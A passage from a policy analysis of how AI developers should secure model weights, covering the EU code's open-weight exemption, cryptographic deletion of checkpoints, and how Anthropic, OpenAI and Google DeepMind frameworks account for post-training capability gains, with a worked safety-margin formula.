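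These rules have one exemption, which lets a company leave a model unprotected if its capabilities "are inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. This makes sense for a model like the finished GPT-4o, since the effort of guarding it is better spent elsewhere. But the exemption could fail when later training improves the private model more than the open one.

GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, below o1's 142.5, and the open-weight model R1, which roughly matched o1, had come out a month earlier. Had the code existed then, OpenAI could have argued that GPT-4.5 was exempt on the day of its release. But if reasoning training had added 22 points, as it may have for GPT-4o's base, the same weights would have supported a score of 159. At the rates of progress used above, open-weight models would have reached that level only around the spring of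 2026, so the exemption would have ended the required protection more than a year too early.

A base model is an even clearer case. The glossary reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* specifies that comparisons under this commitment are between single versions of a model. Alder's base model does badly on most tests, so in May a literal reader could have called it inferior to many open-weight models, even though its developer was turning it into one of the best models in the world.

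Other parts of the code support a stricter reading. Under it, companies should consider a model's expected capabilities when they decide which attackers to guard against. Its rules for dangerous-capability tests require strong elicitation, including fine-tuning, and it takes into account that later post-training, tools or run-time compute can make an earlier risk assessment out of date. A company that followed the purpose of these rules would compare what each model could do after further training, but the exemption itself does not require this.

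It also does not specify which capabilities count or how to measure them. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimated that open models trailed by four to six months on public benchmarks and by eight to ten on private ones. A company that chose public benchmarks could therefore claim the exemption about four months sooner. If an average score is enough, the exemption would also cover a retired model that still leads in hacking or biology.

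Elsewhere, the code requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for missing information and measurement errors when a company wants to treat one model as safe as another. A similar margin for later gains would fix much of what is wrong with the exemption, though someone would have to calculate its size. Until then, a cautious developer would claim the exemption only if an open-weight model was better at every dangerous skill the developer had tested, after comparable further training of both models, and if no close relative of the old model was still in service.

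### How to delete a model

Dragging a file to the bin leaves the data on the disk, and a large developer may have copies of the same weights in several buildings. In September 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the standard American guide to destroying data, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), replacing a 2014 version. Its July 2025 draft defines sanitisation as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort". A developer that expects attacks from states therefore needs a more thorough method than one that worries only about someone buying its old disks.

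Cyber Compliance Watch summarises the guide's three grades of disk erasure. "Clear" means overwriting the storage that users can reach, which defeats casual recovery. "Purge" means using stronger techniques that also defeat a well-equipped laboratory. "Destroy" means shredding or burning the disk.

Cryptographic erasure is usually the most practical way to purge model weights. The developer stores the weights only in encrypted form and destroys the key to delete them. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, but without it Alder's two terabytes are useless, because an attacker would have to search about 10^77 possible keys. Destroying the key also makes every backup encrypted with it unreadable, including off-site tapes that would take days to find and overwrite.

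Deleting a checkpoint by destroying its encryption key works only if the developer prepares for it when first saving the file. If hundreds of checkpoints share one key, the developer can't delete one this way without losing them all. If the key has backups, the developer has to destroy those too. Cloud companies may hold keys for a customer, and NIST notes that the new guide clarifies when relying on externally managed keys may be acceptable. Any copy that an engineer saved without encryption remains readable after the key is destroyed.

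The developer therefore needs a complete list of copies, including compressed versions and models trained from the same base. If Alder's developer deletes the base model but keeps Alder 1.2 on a poorly guarded server, a thief can still get most of the base model's value. The EU code calls for a registry of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, encryption in storage and transit, alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, and decryption only into memory that does not keep its contents. A company that does all this from the start of training will find it fairly easy to delete the weights later.

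Proving that a checkpoint has been destroyed is harder. The developer can record who destroyed which key and when, and have an outside auditor check that the remaining files no longer open. NIST's new guide emphasises this kind of organisation-wide programme over decisions about single disks, and NIST's bulletin says the guide also covers how to establish trust in vendors' erasure tools. But no audit can prove that the registry lists every copy.

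Deleting a checkpoint also does nothing about a usable copy that someone has already stolen. But if a thief copied only the encrypted file and hopes to steal the key later, destroying every copy of the key makes the stolen file permanently useless.

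## How large a margin should security requirements allow?

The EU code's exemption would work better with a margin for later gains, but nobody has settled how large it should be. The margin is how far below a capability threshold a model can be and still get the stronger protection. Every rule that ties protection to capability has this problem. Suppose Alder's developer promises SL4 for any model that could substitute for a leading weapons scientist, and the base model it archives in May falls well short of that. If the developer counts everything that anyone might add to the file over the next ten years, Alder may well qualify for SL4, and so may most of the other models in storage.

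### How Anthropic's rules have changed

Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, since September 2023. The early versions measured progress in effective compute. If an older model would need K times its training compute to match a newer one, the newer model has K times the effective compute, whether the improvement came from more chips or better methods. Effective compute applies the idea of compute-equivalent gain to whole models instead of single techniques.

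The 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools between training runs. It also set a sixfold buffer, so the tests had to flag a model at one sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. In the worst case, the effective compute of a model just below that level could rise fourfold before the next test, which left a factor of 1.5 for everything else.

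In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished its latest tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought these omissions were unlikely to have hidden much of the model's ability. But in Davidson and colleagues' survey, step-by-step reasoning alone was worth more than a ninefold increase in training compute on many tests, which exceeds Anthropic's sixfold buffer. In one field, Anthropic had not designed its tests around that buffer, because it had no method for confidently predicting such a distance.

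The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy dropped the factor of six. It called for new tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Anthropic counted months because it had no measure of how much those improvements added. It also thought the earlier three-month schedule had led its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality.

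Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic could keep a model at the lower standard of protection only if it showed that the model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Testers had to assume that someone might steal the weights, so they used versions without safety training and considered what scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting could add. In a footnote, Anthropic promised to leave headroom in case a thief took the model in the months after testing and improved it until it crossed a threshold.

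That footnote comes closer than anything in the other versions to the relevant quantity, *E*(*s* + *L*), the most a thief could get from the weights by the end of the period of use, but it still falls short. "Widely accessible" covered techniques that a moderately resourced group could use without confidential information or much custom infrastructure, which leaves out what a state with its own AI laboratory could do. The forecasts also had to reach only as far as the next round of tests, while a thief may have years to use the weights. Anthropic added that such effects were very difficult to estimate given the state of research.

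Under version 2.2, if security fell behind, Anthropic would first look for a stopgap, such as moving the weights to an isolated network, and would delete the weights if it found none. It would also pause the training of any model whose capabilities in pre-training matched those of the model it could not yet protect. This comparison misses what post-training will add. By this measure, o3 would have looked no more dangerous than GPT-4o, because their base models had almost the same loss.

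Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the schedule and the fixed levels of protection. It instead calls for a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using a company's products or stealing its weights. For two capabilities, developing novel chemical or biological weapons and automating research, it suggests that such an argument would probably require security roughly in line with RAND's SL4.

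Anthropic includes SL4 only in its recommendations for the whole industry, which it declines to follow unilaterally. On its own, it plans protection at least as strong as ASL-3 for novel weapons, and for automated research it promises "moonshot" research into security. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, reports that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. In a post about the rewritten policy, Anthropic (2026) said that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than expected and that a single company might find the highest levels impossible to meet. It cited RAND's statement that SL5 is "currently not possible".

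Four smaller revisions followed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, still recommends SL4 for the same two capabilities but defines both more narrowly. It is vaguer than Version 2.2 about later gains, with no testing interval based on post-training, no buffer and no forecast period. It does mention harm through "stolen or modified model weights", so a thief's further training counts in principle. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, but the report only has to cover released models and some of those in internal use, so it can leave out an archived base model or an unfinished checkpoint.

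Anthropic was right that it could not justify the number six. But a company that replaces an unreliable number with a general argument can set the margin at zero without noticing, because it doesn't have to write down how much capability it expects a thief to add.

### A threshold that Anthropic met by forecast

The current policy does count expectations in one place. Anthropic considers the threshold for automated research met if it sees, *or expects to see*, AI capabilities improving at twice the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. In an amended filing for its stock-market listing, dated 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. According to the filing, as quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on current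 models. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, although it was uncertain.

Deciding by forecast lets a company act sooner, because test scores show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. METR, which saw the unredacted August Risk Report, calculated from the report's figures that progress was already 1.97 times as fast as normal. It thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. A company that waited for agreement on the data would have lost at least four months.

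The disadvantage is that outsiders cannot check the decision. Zinner notes that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from describing the forecasts for future models, and that the filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind or when it expects them.

Anthropic advises the industry to meet SL4 at this threshold, but the security reviews described earlier put Anthropic itself at or just below SL3. SL4 takes much longer than a few months to build, so it is not reassuring that the company can reply that the models it is worried about do not exist yet. Anthropic has reached the threshold with the work still to do, which a margin should prevent.

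On 30 November Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next model. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Anthropic will use the time to develop new protections, and chief executive Dario Amodei may extend the delay if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory by January. News reports disagree about what the company is delaying. CyberScoop and Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) describe a pause in general release, while the Associated Press' *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a delay in training.

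A delay in release keeps customers from misusing the model, but the weights already exist and somebody can steal them during those six weeks, whereas a delay in training leaves less to steal.

### What other frameworks count

Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first. Both companies have since revised theirs, so the comparison below gives dates.

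In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, with a buffer to cover the gap between tests. A February 2025 revision recommended a security level for each dangerous capability.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for stronger security once a model reached high risk or OpenAI forecast that it would. The April 2025 revision relies more on tests of the finished model, using the best scaffolds available at the time. Testers match their effort to the access that OpenAI expects outsiders to have. For example, they fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to release the weights, as it did with gpt-oss. Someone who steals a closed model's weights gets the same access as someone who downloads an open model, so tests based on planned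 access would leave out much of what a thief could do.

The EU code accounts for later gains more explicitly. When a company decides whether a model's risk is acceptable, it must include a safety margin for improvements after the assessment and for capabilities the tests missed. The code doesn't specify how large this margin should be or what period it should cover. Its rule on expected capabilities, described earlier, applies the same idea to security.

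| Framework | Do later gains count? | Over what period? | Do they affect security? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Yes, within a sixfold buffer | Until the next test, at most three months | Yes |
| Anthropic, 2024–25 | Yes, if the methods are widely accessible | Until the next tests, plus some months after a theft | Yes |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Only in general terms | None given | Yes, but SL4 is only a recommendation |
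| Google DeepMind, 2024–25 | Yes, within a buffer | Three months | Yes |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Mainly through present-day methods | None given | Yes, once a model reaches a high level of capability |
| EU code, 2025 | Yes, within a safety margin | None given | Yes, through expected capabilities |

All of these frameworks apply to security as well as release, but their periods are a weak point because they follow the developer's testing schedule. Three months is a sensible interval when the developer can then retest the model and add protections if the results are bad. After a theft, the developer can still retest its own copy, but it cannot add protections to the stolen one.

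### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not describe a real model. Alder's first post-training brings a fivefold compute-equivalent gain over the base model, at the low end of the typical range in Davidson and colleagues' survey. After that, better methods multiply what anyone can get from the same base by a factor *g* each year. If *T* is the number of years from the first post-training to the end of the thief's use, then

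margin = 5 × g^T

If the stolen weights are used for two years and *g* = 1, meaning that no later discovery makes them more useful, the margin stays at 5. If *g* = 3, the margin over the same period is 5 × 3 × 3 = 45.

In a footnote, Anthropic gives an example in which a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient. But developers can use many algorithmic improvements, such as a better architecture or better pre-training data, only by training a new model. The architecture and pre-training of Alder's base model are already fixed, so a thief gets less than the full threefold improvement in algorithms.

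The forecast by Lifland and colleagues implies a much higher *g*, around 10, partly because it includes techniques that use more run-time compute. The ceiling of 3 therefore applies only to better methods with run-time compute held fixed, and a thief who also uses more compute on each answer could exceed it.

The result depends heavily on *T*.

| Time until the thief's use ends | *g* = 1 | *g* = 2 | *g* = 3 |
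| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 1 year | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 2 years | 5 | 20 | 45 |
| 4 years | 5 | 80 | 405 |

*T* includes the time the file spends in storage. If the developer keeps the base model for two years, and a thief steals it on the last day and uses it for two more years, *T* is four years and the margin at *g* = 2 is 80. If the developer had deleted the file after a month, the margin would have been 21.

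The formula also assumes that gains multiply, which they may not. If a new recipe replaces the first post-training instead of adding to it, only the larger gain counts, and two years at *g* = 3 give a margin of 9 instead of 45. Lifland and colleagues' rule for partial overlap, which counts the largest gain in full and raises the next to the power 0.6, gives 9 × 5^0.6, or about 24. Gains can also reinforce each other, as when fine-tuning produces the first rare successes that reinforcement learning then builds on, so the combined gain can exceed the product.

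The starting value of 5 is no more certain. Epoch AI's rough estimate for the first reasoning methods was 10, which would double every number in the table. A single number for the whole model also doesn't reflect the large differences between skills that the 2023 survey found. A developer worried about hacking would need a separate margin measured on hacking tasks.

These uncertainties look less serious when the margin is converted into time. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, a margin of 5 equals about 9 months of progress, a margin of 20 about 16 months, and a margin of 45 about 21 months. Alder's base would then need the protection that the developer would otherwise plan for a base model finished 9 to 21 months later. Going from the lowest value of *g* (no later gains) to the ceiling therefore moves the date for stronger security by one year.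 If progress is twice as fast as normal, which Anthropic's policy equates with 81-fold growth a year, the shift is about six months.

### Four ways to set protection

Suppose SL4 takes two years to build and Alder's post-training takes five months. Both numbers are invented, but it is realistic that post-training would take less time. Prime Intellect post-trained INTELLECT-3 in two months, while the leading companies were still around SL3 more than two years after RAND called for urgent investment.

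| Rule | When work on SL4 starts | Alder's files in the meantime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raise protection as tests come in | After the tests in October | Weaker protection for two years, unless the developer locks them away |
| Protect for the forecast plus a margin | Two years before the forecast, with its margin, reaches the threshold | Protected if the forecast and margin were large enough |
| Protect every large run from the start | Two years before the next large run | Protected, but the run may have to wait |
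| Limit how long checkpoints exist | Not at all | Fewer files, each exposed for less time |

Raising protection as test results come in wastes the least money, since the developer pays only for dangers it has found. But if stronger protection takes two years to put in place, this approach works only if the developer pauses in the meantime. Anthropic promised to do that in its earlier policies. It now commits to pausing only in certain situations, such as when it has a significant lead over its competitors or when they all have strong protections, though it remains free to pause in others. Six weeks may be enough to fix particular weaknesses, but not to rebuild the systems on which a company trains its models.

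A deadline also gives a company a reason to weaken its own standard. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 had to stop. It argued that the danger at that level came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) was more likely than theft to cause this. That may be correct, but a company that sets its own standard is more likely to find such an argument when it is about to miss the existing one.

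A developer can start in time if it protects for a forecast plus a margin. It must forecast the models of two years from now before it has planned their training. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, the best base model will by then have 81 times as much as today's. The choice between a margin of 5 and one of 45 matters little by comparison, and a developer that expects to need SL4 within three years should start now with either. The margin matters more for models close to the threshold, where it determines which ones go into the protected systems first.

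A developer that protects every large run at a high level avoids arguments about tests and margins. It sets the level of protection when it plans the run, and the January checkpoints get the same protection as the finished model. But "large" is hard to define. Ranking runs by training compute would probably have put GPT-4.5 above GPT-5, and a compute threshold would miss a small model with heavy reinforcement learning. The developer could instead include any run that starts from a protected base model or is meant to produce one of its best models. The rule would also commit the developer to a level of security that, according to the latest reported reviews, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has reached. Taken literally, it would stop large runs until somebody had built the necessary security systems.

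Limiting how long checkpoints exist is the only one of these measures that a developer could adopt this month. Deleting hundreds of intermediate files removes targets and, as the example showed, shortens *T*. But the developer can't delete the base model, which it needs for Alder 1.1 and 1.2, or the released model while customers are using it. A thief who is already inside the network also needs much less than a month to steal a checkpoint.

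These measures work better together because some weight files are easier to isolate than others. The developer can move an unused base model to disconnected storage within days, much like the isolated network that Anthropic listed as a stopgap in 2025. It can also delete checkpoints it doesn't plan to use. The slow and expensive security work then has to cover only the systems used to train and serve models, and the developer can set the deadline for it from the forecast and its margin. Test results can justify a higher security level, but a low score from a base model shouldn't justify a lower one.

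### Do such margins have a limit?

Critics of large margins can object that no test can rule out methods nobody has invented, so by this reasoning every old model would need the same protection as the best one. The burdens of security, meanwhile, are certain. Anthropic expected ASL-3 security alone to occupy 5% to 10% of its employees, and stricter levels restrict how researchers work with the weights every day. Security also brings a competitive disadvantage, since Anthropic argues that if careful developers slow down alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace.

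A developer that protects Alder too strongly wastes money and time, but it can relax the rules next month. It cannot recall a copied file, so it may not get a second chance if the protection is too weak. This is the usual argument for erring on the side of caution, and it is a good one, but it can't be used to decide how large the margin should be, because it applies equally to a model that could never do any harm.

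A developer can set a limit on the margin by comparing the cost of extra security with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that SL4 costs $200 million a year more than SL3 and lowers the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 1%. If there is a one in five chance that the weights will become dangerous while a thief can use them, SL4 is worth the extra cost when the harm would exceed $25 billion. If the chance is one in a thousand, the harm would have to exceed $5 trillion. This justifies only a fairly small margin for ordinary cybercrime, but may justify a larger one for biological weapons, since a severe pandemic could cost more than $5 trillion.

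The margin is also limited because old weights can only improve so far and open-weight models catch up with them. Neither limit depends on guessing the harm. If open models overtake Alder's base at every dangerous skill after, say, 14 months, the developer has no reason to use four years in the formula.

The competitive argument is weaker for theft than for other risks, because a developer that saves a year by neglecting security can lose that lead in a day if a rival's government copies the weights. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who heads a leading AI company, calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable but argues that companies need to slow down enough to get through this period safely. Amodei's proposed principles for legislation include pacing the most advanced AI and setting speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. If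 such limits gave every large developer the same extra year, they would remove most of the competitive disadvantage of a margin, and the year would roughly cover the difference between 5 and 45.
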